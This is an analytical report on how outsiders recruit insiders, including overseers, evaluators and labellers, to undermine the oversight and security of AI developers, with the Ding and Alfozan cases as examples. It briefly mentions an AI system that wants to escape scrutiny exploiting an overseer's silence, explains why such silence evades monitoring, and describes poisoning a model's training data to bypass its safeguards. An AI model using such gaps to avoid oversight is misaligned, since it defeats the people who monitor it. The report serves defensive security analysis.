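# Insider recruitment as a threat to the oversight of AI systems

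## Insiders, overseers and outside recruiters

Insider recruitment means secretly getting someone whom an organisation trusts to work against it. Intelligence services are best known for this, but criminal groups and commercial rivals do it too. Companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are a new kind of target. They rely on particular people to test their systems, monitor them in use, decide when to release them and keep intruders out, and an outsider who recruits one of those people may not need to break into anything. Developers also give some of this checking to AI systems, which raises the question of whether an outsider could recruit those systems too.

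Most of the vocabulary comes from personnel security, which deals with the people an organisation gives access to. It needs some adjusting to fit the oversight of AI.

### Access plus trust

In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer (2025) define an insider as someone who "betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways". (Paul Martin used to head the British government's protective-security agency, and Sarah Mercer is a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute.) An organisation trusts someone by giving them access to what it values, such as data, infrastructure or its reputation, and the insider exploits that access, or intends to, in ways that could do harm. This excludes a burglar, whom the organisation never trusted, and an employee who neither misuses their access nor intends to. *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, their earlier commentary for the British defence think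 tank RUSI, presents the same idea and says the definition works for AI if "entity" replaces "person".

Governments use the word "insider" differently. *Defining Insider Threats*, a page by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an insider as anyone who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them, including vendors and repair workers. The threat is that such a person will use the access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to do harm. This covers both a saboteur and an employee who mistypes an email address and sends a sensitive document to a competitor. CISA revised its longer guide to the subject in September 2026, and it still covers negligence and accidents, according to Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026).

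NPSA, the British agency that Martin once headed, made a similar change in May 2023. Its old definition of an insider required a person to exploit their access or intend to. NPSA dropped that requirement partly because its research had traced harm to unintentional as well as deliberate acts. The old usage had also caused confusion, because the same word referred to both the whole workforce and the few people in it who pose a threat.

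The government usage is better for discussing recruitment because it covers people whom nobody has approached yet. An insider is a person or AI agent with authorised access to an organisation's systems, information or decisions. Calling someone an insider does not imply wrongdoing. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions with tools over many steps. An overseer is an insider whose work is to monitor, test, approve, restrict or secure an AI system. Overseers can include contractors, outside evaluators and auditors. A recruiter is the outside party that seeks an insider's secret cooperation, or the person or system acting for that party. Recruitment is obtaining an insider's knowing and secret cooperation against the organisation that trusts them.

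The word "decisions" is included because someone can have the authority to approve a model's release, yet may hold no copy of the model and no password worth stealing.

The word "knowing" excludes accidents such as a mistyped address. Martin and Mercer treat intentionality (whether the insider knows the act is illicit) and external influence (whether an outsider directs it) as separate variables, and both are high in cases of recruitment. They judge that the insiders with the greatest potential for harm are those whom a capable outsider recruits and directs. That is plausible, since a lone employee has access but usually lacks the equipment, patience and buyers that a foreign state can supply. But this is the judgement of practitioners, who give no count of cases and call the evidence on insider risk flimsy for both humans and AI systems.

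Security professionals disagree about whether software can be an insider. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*, the new material on AI in the US guide deals with AI that someone uses to manipulate or deceive, which makes the AI a tool. In SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar*, Rex Booth, head of information security at the software company SailPoint, goes further and counts machine accounts and AI agents as insiders, alongside contractors and vendors.

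### Who oversees AI systems

Under NPSA's *Role-Based Protective Security Risk Assessment Guidance* (2023), organisations identify the threats and risks associated with each role. The table below is a rough version of that exercise for AI oversight. A recruiter could gain information, access, a favourable decision or silence, and most roles offer more than one of these.

| Overseer | Ordinary work | What a recruiter could gain |
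|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers | Study how a model behaves and where its safeguards fail | Information about unpublished weaknesses and methods; often access to unreleased models |
| Reviewers of monitoring alerts | Read the cases that automated monitors flag | Silence about a real problem; information about what the monitors look for |
| People who approve releases | Decide whether a model goes out, and with what restrictions | A favourable decision, or early word of the decision |
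| Security staff | Control accounts and networks, investigate intrusions | Access for someone else; silence during an investigation |
| Data labellers | Write and grade the examples from which a model learns | Some influence on the model's behaviour; information about what the developer is training |
| Embedded outside evaluators | Test a model from inside the developer's systems while working for another body | Early access; a softer or later finding |
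| Auditors | Check whether a developer did what it promised | A favourable opinion; a survey of the developer's weak points |
| Inspectors | Check compliance for a public authority | Silence about a breach; information about facilities |

Few people would call data labellers overseers, but their grades help to set what training rewards, so in aggregate they restrict a model as surely as a release committee does. Martin and Mercer observe that many technology companies give this work to poorly paid gig workers whose ethical values are largely unknown. The weakness lies with the employers, who trust these workers without making the usual checks. It is hard to say how much a single labeller could change. One person's grades are a small share of the total, but a small share may sometimes be enough. *AI Integrity*, from the AI policy institute IAPS, describes how a security researcher known as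 Pliny the Liberator, working alone in 2025 and with no inside position, gave users a way around the DeepSeek R1 model's safeguards by planting text in public code repositories from which the model learned.

Outside evaluators' findings are valuable because the evaluators are independent, but this also means that people with access to an unreleased model work for a second employer with its own vetting and security. ThreatCluster's summary, *RUSI Report Highlights Security Risks in Frontier AI Safety Testing*, says that a May 2026 RUSI study found inconsistent standards and weak access controls in third-party testing and warned of theft, tampering and exploitation by states. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, reports that an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026, on the day of its limited launch, through access that the company had given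 to a contractor. This second-hand account is not evidence of recruitment, but it does suggest how far a contractor's access can extend.

### What silence is worth

A thief has to move something out of the organisation, and much security work consists of monitoring what leaves. RAND (2024), the American research organisation, chose to study the theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that encode what it can do) in *Securing AI Model Weights* partly because the files run to terabytes, which makes unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. Other secrets are smaller but must still get out. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND's successor study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), points out that a valuable technique can pass in a short conversation or a few lines of code.

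An overseer can cause harm by keeping quiet, without moving any data. An alert reviewer might mark a case as harmless, an evaluator might leave one test out of the write-up, or a security analyst might ignore an odd login. NPSA's definition of insider risk covers this because it includes harm from "the action or inaction of an insider", but tools that look for unusual downloads would not detect it.

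An overseer's silence can also have an innocent explanation, because honest overseers often miss things. Suppose, for illustration, that a reviewer receives fifty alerts a year that deserve escalation, and that an honest reviewer, when tired or hurried, misses one in ten. An honest reviewer would then miss about five in an ordinary year, and chance alone would often make it three or seven. A reviewer who has agreed to overlook one particular alert would miss about six, so nobody could identify that person from the totals. To catch the omission, someone would have to review the same alert again.

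Recruiting an overseer to stay silent is useful only alongside some other operation (an intrusion, a tampered model, a release that should not go ahead), and that operation can fail or be discovered even if the recruit stays silent. The recruit also has to be the person who sees the evidence. If two people read every alert, or if alerts are assigned to reviewers at random, recruiting one reviewer helps much less.

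The published frameworks concentrate on theft. RAND's 2024 study did not cover the integrity of models, meaning their freedom from tampering, and IAPS argues that integrity gets too little attention generally. RAND's two studies, on weights and on algorithmic insights, are both about protecting secrets. They are only partly useful for understanding what a corrupt approver or evaluator could do.

### Who recruits, and what they want

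States probably seek the widest range of things from insiders. A foreign government might want weights, training methods, early knowledge of what a rival's next model can do, or a secret change to a system that its adversary will rely on. Stolen weights provide a working model immediately. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that the advantage from stolen methods carries over to every later model, but only for someone with the computing power, data and engineers to use them.

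That condition helps distinguish the other recruiters. A criminal group can seldom train a frontier model, so a training method is worth only what a buyer will pay for it, but running a stolen model is much cheaper than training one. CISA uses the term "collusive threats" for cases in which an insider collaborates with an outside attacker, and says that these frequently involve cybercriminals who recruit staff to enable fraud, theft of intellectual property or espionage. A competing developer already has the computers and engineers, so it would mainly want the training methods, perhaps along with release dates and test results.

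Movements are harder to classify. One that opposes AI development might want damaging documents or a halted release, and one that believes models should be free to all might want the weights made public. Neither would care much about resale value. The last possible recruiter is another AI system. If it sought to escape scrutiny, the alert reviewer's silence would be as useful to it as to any government.

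RAND's 2024 study provides a scale for grading these parties by strength. RAND interviewed 32 experts, two of them specialists in insider threats, and sorted attacks on AI developers into five categories of "operational capacity" (OC). Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the categories unchanged.

| Category | An operation roughly comparable to | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
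| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; also insiders, with less money and skill but significant access | Well-known criminal hacker groups, industrial spies, well-resourced terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | A hundred people from varied professions, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources behind them | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
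| OC5 | A thousand people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | The top-priority operations of the most capable states |

Placing insiders in OC3 can mislead. RAND grouped disgruntled employees with criminal syndicates because robust defence against either costs about the same. The scale is cumulative, so an OC4 state has every capability of an OC3 actor, and the scheme formally covers a state that has recruited an employee. But a company that files "insiders" under OC3 may prepare for a resentful engineer acting alone and forget that the same engineer could be working with an intelligence service. The company ought to grade a recruited insider at the same level as the recruiter.

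Money and headcount are also poor guides to who can recruit insiders. The twenty experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated human-intelligence threats, such as bribery, extortion and planted candidates, as highly feasible for adversaries at every level, including OC1, and the workshop participants ranked them above every other category of threat. Two years earlier, RAND's interviewees had agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk but differed widely on how feasible human-intelligence methods were. The newer ratings are a small group's judgements about secrets leaking, and part of the group's concern was employees who talk too freely at conferences, which doesn't require a recruiter.

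### Four borderline cases

An employee who openly leaves to join a rival developer has not been recruited in the sense used here, even if the rival mostly wants what the person knows, because their access ends and there is no secret cooperation. CISA and NPSA still count former staff as insiders, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues are particularly worried about them because they may not recognise that what they remember is proprietary. The narrower meaning used here is more useful for oversight, because someone who has left can still talk but can no longer approve a release or let an alert pass. It would be recruitment if the rival secretly got the employee to send files or skew a test result before resigning. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2025 indictment in which US prosecutors accused a technology worker of uploading his employer's proprietary information and leaving to start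 a company. Such conduct is recruitment only if an outside party secretly arranged it while the person still held the job.

Whistleblowing does not count as insider recruitment, though an angry employer may call it betrayal. Whistleblowers take inside information to a regulator, a court or the public to expose a wrong, whereas a recruiter wants the cooperation to stay hidden. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list whistleblower reporting and protection among their security measures. The line is not sharp. A reporter's long-standing confidential source cooperates knowingly, secretly and against the employer's wishes, which fits the wording of the definition, and the case differs only because the material is openly published. If the outside party keeps the material for its own use and wants the source to stay in the job, it is recruiting, whatever the source believes.

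CISA counts an employee who is tricked into opening a malicious attachment as an insider threat, but the employee is not a recruit, because they don't know they are breaking their employer's trust. The same goes for a researcher who unsuspectingly gives away a method to a friendly stranger at a conference. But someone who agrees to pass confidential test results to a supposed consultancy that is really a foreign service is a recruit, because they know they are secretly breaking their employer's trust, even though they are wrong about who recruited them. A person who was tricked can also become a recruit later, if they learn what they have done and carry on under threat.

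If an overseer's own chief executive presses them to approve a model, the result may be as bad as anything a foreign service could arrange, and may be worse for the public. But the pressure comes from inside the organisation, so this is a failure of governance rather than outside recruitment, and vetting staff for foreign contacts will not prevent it. The classification depends on whose trust the overseer holds. An auditor or embedded evaluator works for another body, to which the developer's chief executive is an outsider. If the executive secretly obtains a softened report from the evaluator, the developer has recruited the evaluator. An outside adversary may also be behind the chief executive's pressure. Both RAND studies list "organizational leverage attacks", in which an adversary builds a financial or legal hold over a company and uses it to force access. An overseer might see only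 an instruction from above. If the chief executive is knowingly and secretly serving the adversary, the chief executive is the recruit.

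## Recruited, volunteered, planted or acting alone

An evaluator who secretly copies a developer's test results could have started in several ways. A foreign intelligence service might have approached the evaluator when they were already working there, which is recruitment in post, or the evaluator might have contacted the service first, as a volunteer. The service might have sent the evaluator to apply for the job, which is infiltration. Or the evaluator might have been acting alone, with no outside party involved.

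Defenders care about the difference because a measure that blocks one route may do nothing about another. Checks before hiring might catch a planted candidate, but not an employee whom a recruiter approaches three years later. Asking staff to report suspicious approaches won't stop an employee who makes the first contact.

### Telling the routes apart

| Route | Who makes the first move | Evidence that would show it | What it can be confused with |
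|---|---|---|---|
| Recruited in post | The outside party, after the insider is hired | An approach that came before the first harmful act; requests for particular material or a particular decision | An ordinary job offer from a rival |
| Volunteered | The insider | A message offering access or information, with no earlier approach | Recruitment in which the first approach left no trace |
| Infiltrated | The outside party, before the insider is hired | Instructions to apply for the job; a false identity or work history | Innocent ties to another country; recruitment soon after joining |
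| Acting alone | The insider | Harmful acts that no outsider asked for or knew about | Any other route, if investigators missed the contact |

Investigators usually have dates before anything else, and dates can rule out some explanations. If an employee began copying files in March and first heard from a foreign company in June, the company's message did not prompt the copying. But investigators may not know about an earlier contact, since a conversation over dinner leaves no record.

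Requests from an outsider are better evidence of recruitment. A message in which the outsider names the document they want, or the test result they want softened, is hard to explain innocently. Payment and delivery are weaker evidence because they show only that the two parties cooperated, and an intelligence service pays volunteers as well as recruits.

An outsider may also benefit from a betrayal without having asked for it. xAI sued its rival OpenAI over trade secrets that former xAI employees had allegedly taken. According to *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, an article by the American law firm Beck Reed Riden, the claim failed early because it was not plausible to infer that OpenAI had induced the alleged theft. xAI also had not alleged that OpenAI received the material. So a rival that hires people who took files has not necessarily recruited them as insiders.

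The routes describe how a betrayal starts, and a case can move from one route to another. Someone who copies files alone may later look for a buyer and so become a volunteer. An intelligence service that accepts a volunteer will probably start giving them instructions, and from then on the volunteer is as dangerous as a recruit.

### How often each route occurs

The 2013 *Insider Data Collection Study* from CPNI, the predecessor of the British agency NPSA, gives some idea of the proportions. It examined more than 120 British cases from the public and private sectors and classed 76% as self-initiated, meaning that the person saw a chance to misuse their access once they were already in the job. Deliberate infiltration accounted for 6%. The other 18% includes people whom an outsider recruited or exploited after they joined.

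The 76% covers two of the routes above, volunteering and acting alone. It would count both an employee who decides on their own to sell documents to a newspaper or a foreign embassy and one who falsifies the accounts and tells nobody. The figure is therefore not the share of insiders who acted without an outside party.

Katherine Herbig's *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (2017) covers a narrower subject over a longer period. Herbig wrote it for PERSEREC, the US Defense Department's research centre on personnel security. She used public information on 209 Americans involved in espionage or related offences, and compared those who began before 1980, during the 1980s and from 1990 onwards. A clear majority had volunteered. Foreign intelligence officers recruited some of the rest, and friends or relatives recruited others.

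It would be a mistake to combine the two sets of figures, because espionage nearly always involves an outside party, actual or intended, so people acting alone hardly appear in Herbig's sample, whereas the British study covered many kinds of workplace misconduct. Both studies found, however, that most known insiders made the first move themselves, and money was a prominent motive in each.

It is uncertain how far this applies to AI developers. Both studies predate the present industry, and Herbig's subjects often worked in government or the armed forces, where security officers had vetted them and warned them about foreign approaches. Engineers at a young company may have been neither vetted nor warned. They may also get many more approaches, since recruiters for ordinary jobs contact them constantly.

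Neither study counts the people who refused, either. If a service approached fifty employees and one agreed, only that one might eventually appear in a dataset. The proportions therefore describe how known insiders started, not how likely an approach is to succeed.

### The people nobody caught

A larger problem is that both datasets contain only people who were discovered. If some routes are easier to discover than others, the proportions will be wrong even if every case is classified correctly.

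A route's share of the dataset depends on how many people take it and how likely they are to be caught and recorded, compared with other routes. Suppose that 100 insiders volunteer and 100 agree to an approach, and that investigators catch 30% of the volunteers but only 10% of the recruits. The dataset will contain 30 volunteers and 10 recruits, so volunteers will make up three quarters of the known cases even though the two routes were equally common.

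The real bias may run this way, because a volunteer has to contact strangers, perhaps through an embassy that counterintelligence officers are watching, and the person who answers may be an undercover officer. A recruit deals with an experienced service that has chosen when and how to make contact. But a recruit's name is in the service's files, where a defector may find it. People acting alone have no partner who could expose them, so many of them may never be found. Nobody knows the values of *d*, so the true proportions can't be worked out from the proportions among known cases.

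Even when an insider is discovered, the public record may be incomplete. A company may dismiss an employee quietly to avoid publicity, and prosecutors tend to bring the charge they can prove, so a researcher who relies on public records will miss some outside parties. When investigators find a culprit but no contact, the case is likely to be classified as self-started, which makes acting alone something of a default category. The two best-documented recent cases at AI companies both show how much the classification depends on whether investigators find a contact.

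### Linwei Ding and Google

Google hired Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, as a software engineer in 2019. His work gave him access to confidential information about the supercomputers on which the company trains AI models. Prosecutors later brought a case against him, which Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* and NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* summarise.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
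| 21 May 2022 | Ding begins uploading confidential Google files to a personal account |
| Around June 2022 | He is in talks to become chief technology officer of Rongshu, an early-stage Chinese company |
| Late 2022 | He travels to China and visits Rongshu; from about December he joins meetings with investors |
| 2023 | He founds his own company in China, Zhisuan, which proposes to build systems for training large AI models |
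| 2 May 2023 | The uploads end |
| November 2023 | He circulates a Zhisuan document that proposes to copy and improve on Google's computing platform |
| Late 2023 | He applies to a government-backed "talent plan" in Shanghai |
| December 2023 | He downloads the files to his own computer, less than two weeks before leaving Google |

Prosecutors said that Ding did not tell Google about either company. They also alleged that while he was in China promoting Zhisuan, an intern used his identification card so that Ding would appear to be at the office.

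Rongshu offered Ding the post, but the published accounts do not establish who opened the talks. NDTV Profit dates the talks to within weeks of the first upload, and Mint dates the offer to several months after it. Both could be right, and either way the uploads began before the earliest contact that the accounts date. An offer of a senior job is not in itself a request for an employer's files, and nobody has shown publicly that Rongshu asked for them.

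Ding founded Zhisuan, so the question of whether it recruited him hardly arises. The talent plan is less clear. The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026) reports trial evidence that he applied to it and wrote of helping China build computing infrastructure of an international standard. Although Ding made the approach, such programmes exist to attract experts from abroad, so the Chinese authorities had in effect invited anyone qualified to apply. His application therefore falls somewhere between volunteering and being recruited.

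Ding's lawyers told the jury at the start of the trial that the files did not meet the legal definition of trade secrets, and that Google and the prosecutors were turning company rules into crimes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). In closing, they argued that there was no evidence he intended to use the files for his company or for the Chinese government, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

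In January 2026 the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires that the defendant intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out part of the verdict, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). In his order, quoted in Mint, he found too little evidence that between May 2022 and April 2023 Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. Ding applied to the talent plan months after that period ended.

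The theft convictions remained. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. The prison term was above the standard range of zero to six months, which the judge thought too low for such a serious theft. Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*, a $25,000 fine.

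Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Hess (2026), in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, reports that in October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him. The sanctions are evidence of what American officials believe about his business network, not a court's finding that anyone in it recruited him.

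On the public evidence, Ding began by acting alone and later came closer to volunteering. The FBI described the January verdict as the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. A researcher compiling a list of cases would have recorded him as a spy for a foreign state that spring but as a thief of trade secrets in the autumn, though Ding had done nothing new in between.

### Abdulrahman Alfozan and OpenAI

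The Alfozan case is still before the courts, and everything below about his conduct is an allegation. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) summarises the criminal complaint. Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national, had worked at OpenAI as an engineer since July 2025. On about 30 September 2026, staff found an audio recorder hidden behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco, and the company concluded that someone had installed it about two days earlier. Meetings in the room often dealt with unpublished research, product plans and relations with governments. Alfozan was not authorised to attend them, but security cameras had recorded him near the room on several dates before the discovery.

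The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him. A prosecutor later told the court that investigators had recovered 540 recordings from one of his devices, dozens of them allegedly of OpenAI meetings. Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*, which cites the New York Times for this, reports that the prosecutor also mentioned trade-secret material on his computer. OpenAI has found no sign that he improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data, according to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*, citing Fortune.

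#### The alleged Saudi contacts

Most of what is publicly known about an outside party comes from prosecutors' arguments for keeping Alfozan in jail. According to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*, prosecutors allege that he exchanged frequent WhatsApp messages with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family throughout 2025 and 2026. This person allegedly urged him repeatedly to return and join a Saudi AI initiative. Prosecutors allege that he agreed but said he would stay until his OpenAI shares vested.

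One message told Alfozan that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did. He replied "100", a common way of agreeing, as AFP's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* explains. Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026), an unsigned local report, dates that exchange to May 2026 and says that court records describe messages between him and representatives of the Saudi communications ministry.

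Investigators also say he used an internal OpenAI tool to search for information about the company's meetings with that ministry and with HUMAIN, a Saudi state-backed AI company. He had a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October, three days after his arrest. His wife and baby flew out on 10 October on tickets that prosecutors say a Saudi military official had bought.

These allegations describe someone recruiting Alfozan for a job. Job recruitment is ordinary and mostly lawful. Insider recruitment would require evidence that somebody asked him to record meetings, or secretly arranged to receive the recordings while he still worked at OpenAI. The published accounts of the prosecutors' filings contain no such request or arrangement.

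#### The charge and the defence

The government has charged Alfozan with one count of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison, and he has pleaded not guilty. Constantin (2026), in *Former OpenAI engineer accused of planting a bug faces trial in January*, points out that the government has not charged him with espionage. Senior officials' public statements went further than the charge. When the Department of Justice announced the arrest, Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, linked it to protecting American intellectual property from foreign threats.

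Prosecutors were more careful about motive in court. In an October filing quoted in AFP's *US judge orders engineer held without bail in OpenAI recording device case* (2026), they left open whether he wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both. By late November, Hindustan Times reports, they had told the court that they knew of no evidence that he had engaged in espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign government's agent. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026), which relays CNBC, the defence instead said in its motion for his release that prosecutors had admitted to finding no *new* evidence for those theories. Prosecutors replied that the defence wrongly assumed their investigation was over.

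According to press accounts of the hearings, his lawyers have argued mainly about bail and the lack of evidence of espionage. They say he has lived in the United States for 15 years, became a permanent resident in 2020 and had a citizenship interview booked for 6 November. One of them, David Rizk, has said that most if not all of the government's concerns will prove unfounded.

#### Bail and trial

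The argument over bail has also focused on Saudi support. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to cover Alfozan's whole bond and promised not to issue him travel documents, but the offer seems to have counted against him. KQED's *San Francisco Judge Denies Bail to Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* reports that Magistrate Judge Alex Tse called it "problematic" and asked why he should trust the Saudi government to protect American interests. On 19 October, Tse ordered Alfozan held.

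On 24 November, after the prosecutors' statement about the lack of espionage evidence, Tse changed course and allowed Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," the judge said. Alfozan had to put up half the bond, and three friends guaranteed the rest. He must wear a GPS ankle monitor, keep to a curfew and stay in the Northern District of California.

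The next day, prosecutors asked the court to revoke the release, arguing that Alfozan's connections to Saudi Arabia, including his communications with officials, gave him an incentive to flee. His lawyer answered that Alfozan was obeying every condition. The court set a hearing for 3 December. Reports published that day, including KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*, describe the hearing as upcoming, so they don't establish whether he went back to jail. The trial is set for 20 January 2027 before Judge Chhabria, who also tried Ding. The defence had asked for a speedy trial but, according to Hindustan Times, now plans to seek a delay.

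#### Which route would it be?

If the allegations about the recorder are true, all four routes are still possible. Alfozan might have wanted the recordings for his own career, without any outsider knowing about them. He might have meant to offer them to his next employer, which would make him a volunteer. Somebody in Saudi Arabia might have asked for them after he joined OpenAI. He would be an infiltrator only if he was already serving an outside party when he applied. Messages that go back to some point in 2025 do not show this, because he joined in the middle of that year and could have known a royal without working for one.

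There was much stronger evidence of an outside party in an earlier Saudi case. According to AFP, a jury in 2022 convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of spying for Saudi officials who wanted to unmask critics on the platform. Ali Alzabarah, another former employee accused of helping the officials, left the United States before prosecutors could charge him. Prosecutors in Alfozan's case cited Alzabarah's departure as a reason to refuse bail. That departure is relevant to whether Alfozan might flee, but it isn't evidence of what Alfozan did or for whom.

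### No known case aimed at oversight

There appears to be no public case of an outsider recruiting someone to weaken the oversight of an AI system rather than to obtain secrets. This is based on cases that have reached the courts and the press, not on a systematic search of records in every country. Ding took technical documents, and prosecutors accuse Alfozan of recording conversations. No one has accused either man of altering a test result, suppressing an alert or approving something he should have stopped.

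How reassuring the lack of public cases is depends on how likely such a case would be to come to light. If there had been *k* cases, each with an independent chance *p* of becoming public, the chance that none had become public would be (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. For five cases with an even chance of exposure each, that is about 3%, so the lack of public cases would be good evidence that there had not been five. If the chance of exposure were only 10%, the result would be 59%, and the lack of public cases would be very weak evidence. Of the two, a 10% chance of exposure seems closer to the truth for an overseer who merely keeps quiet, since silence can look like an honest mistake.

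There may also have been few attempts. Jobs in AI oversight are new and few, and a state that wants to catch up with a leading developer has more obvious uses for a recruit, such as stealing secrets. But cases outside AI suggest that insiders do more than disclose secrets. Roughly four in ten of the cases in CPNI's study involved process corruption, nearly as many as involved unauthorised disclosure. CPNI used the term for improperly altering an internal process or system for an unauthorised purpose.

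## How outsiders choose whom to approach

An outsider who wants help inside an AI company has thousands of employees and contractors to choose from, most of whom would be no use. Security agencies and former intelligence officers have published a fair amount about how recruiters choose whom to approach. They mostly wrote about government and defence staff, so applying their accounts to people who oversee AI takes some inference.

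A recruiter needs to know four things about a person: what they have access to, whether the recruiter can contact them, whether they might agree, and whether they would report the approach. The single label "vulnerability" hides the differences between these, because someone can be easy to contact but very unlikely to agree, or unlikely either to agree or to tell anyone.

### What a recruiter needs to know

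Some people in modest jobs have access to a lot of sensitive information. The *CI Best Practices booklet* from the US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) lists secretaries and executive assistants as likely targets because they have leaders' calendars, contact lists and proprietary information. An assistant who schedules release meetings at an AI company may learn about problems with a model before most of the company's researchers do.

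Potential recruits are usually easy to contact. AI safety researchers put their names on papers, speak at conferences and often list their employer online. Someone who avoids all this may still have friends who don't. Canada's intelligence service warns in *Safeguarding our secrets* that foreign services also try to recruit the friends and family of people in sensitive jobs.

Outsiders find it much harder to judge whether someone might agree, and most people probably would not. *Clearance Holders*, a guide on Military.com, describes intelligence operatives working through many contacts to find the "one or two exceptions" who may be susceptible.

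A recruiter can tolerate a refusal if nobody else hears about it, and not everyone who refuses reports the approach. Someone may delete a strange message, or turn down an offer and keep quiet because they are embarrassed or unsure what it was. A book extract on the bookseller Biblio's website describes the textbook recruiter as cultivating a target until the person might consider a proposal "without denouncing the recruiter to the authorities".

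Under American defence rules, personnel who fail to report suspicious contacts can face fines or prison, according to *Foreign Collection Methods*, a guide from CDSE, the Defense Department's security training centre. Most people who oversee commercial AI models have no duty to report such contacts unless their employer imposes one. A penalty could also discourage reporting by someone who answered several questions before becoming suspicious, since they would have to admit to those earlier answers.

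The people with the most access may not be the most willing to help an outsider. A person who approves releases is probably well paid and may believe strongly in the company's work. A contractor with no stake in the company may be more open to an offer but see only a small batch of data. The Canadian page describes a similar pattern among people who answer fake job advertisements. They are willing to write for an unknown client but often have no direct access to classified information.

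Sometimes one person has both access to secrets and a motive to sell them. *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment*, Burkett's 2013 article in the CIA's journal, recounts that Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who feared bankruptcy, walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in 1985 and offered information for $50,000. Because Ames volunteered, the Soviet officers did not have to find him.

### The recruitment cycle

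Intelligence officers describe recruitment as a cycle. Burkett lists six stages and Strike Source (2020), a blog by former practitioners, lists four, but the usual order is to spot, assess, develop, propose and handle. Recruiters spot people through public profiles, CVs and professional events, so the employer sees almost nothing at this stage, although it can check how much its staff reveal online. Recruiters then assess what the person knows and wants, and the person may notice odd questions about their work. While the recruiter develops the relationship, the signs are regular contact with someone whose interest is hard to explain and, often, a move to an encrypted messaging service. The recruiter then proposes secret cooperation, which the employer will probably learn about only if the person reports it. In the handling stage, the recruiter assigns tasks and collects the results. By then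 the recruit is misusing their access, and the employer can look for copied files, unexplained payments or altered decisions, though an overseer who only keeps quiet leaves much less evidence.

An extract on Biblio's site says that recruitment seldom follows the training manuals. But a pamphlet from the American defence-security group FISWG says that approaches are almost never impulsive, and that foreign intelligence services still invest heavily in choosing targets even though many Americans volunteer to spy. If that is right, there is usually a period after the target has met the recruiter but before the target has agreed to anything, and that is when an employer has its best chance of hearing about the recruiter.

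The target of an approach may have little to report. According to Burkett, the Office of Strategic Services, the CIA's wartime predecessor, taught its officers to leave themselves a way out in case the target refused. Someone who turns down a vague suggestion might reasonably wonder whether it was a proposal at all.

### Approaches through networking sites

The best public evidence on how approaches begin concerns professional networking sites. In 2021 MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, knew of more than 10,000 cases over five years in which "malicious profiles" had approached British nationals, and thought the figure was probably conservative, according to Civil Service World's *Civil servants warned of spying link to social media contacts*. In October 2023 its director general, Ken McCallum, said that Chinese spies had tried to contact over 20,000 people in Britain online, according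 to The Independent's *MI5 boss says Chinese espionage in UK on ‘epic’ scale*. The two figures can't be compared to show a trend, because the first counts cases involving any malicious profile, while the second counts people and covers only Chinese approaches. Neither includes how many people agreed.

These warnings apply to private companies too. CPNI's *Think before you link*, which its successor NPSA inherited, covers people in business and academia who say they have access to sensitive technology or research. By 2023 MI5 was also worried about innovation at start-ups, according to National Technology News' *20,000 Brits approached online by Chinese spies, says MI5*.

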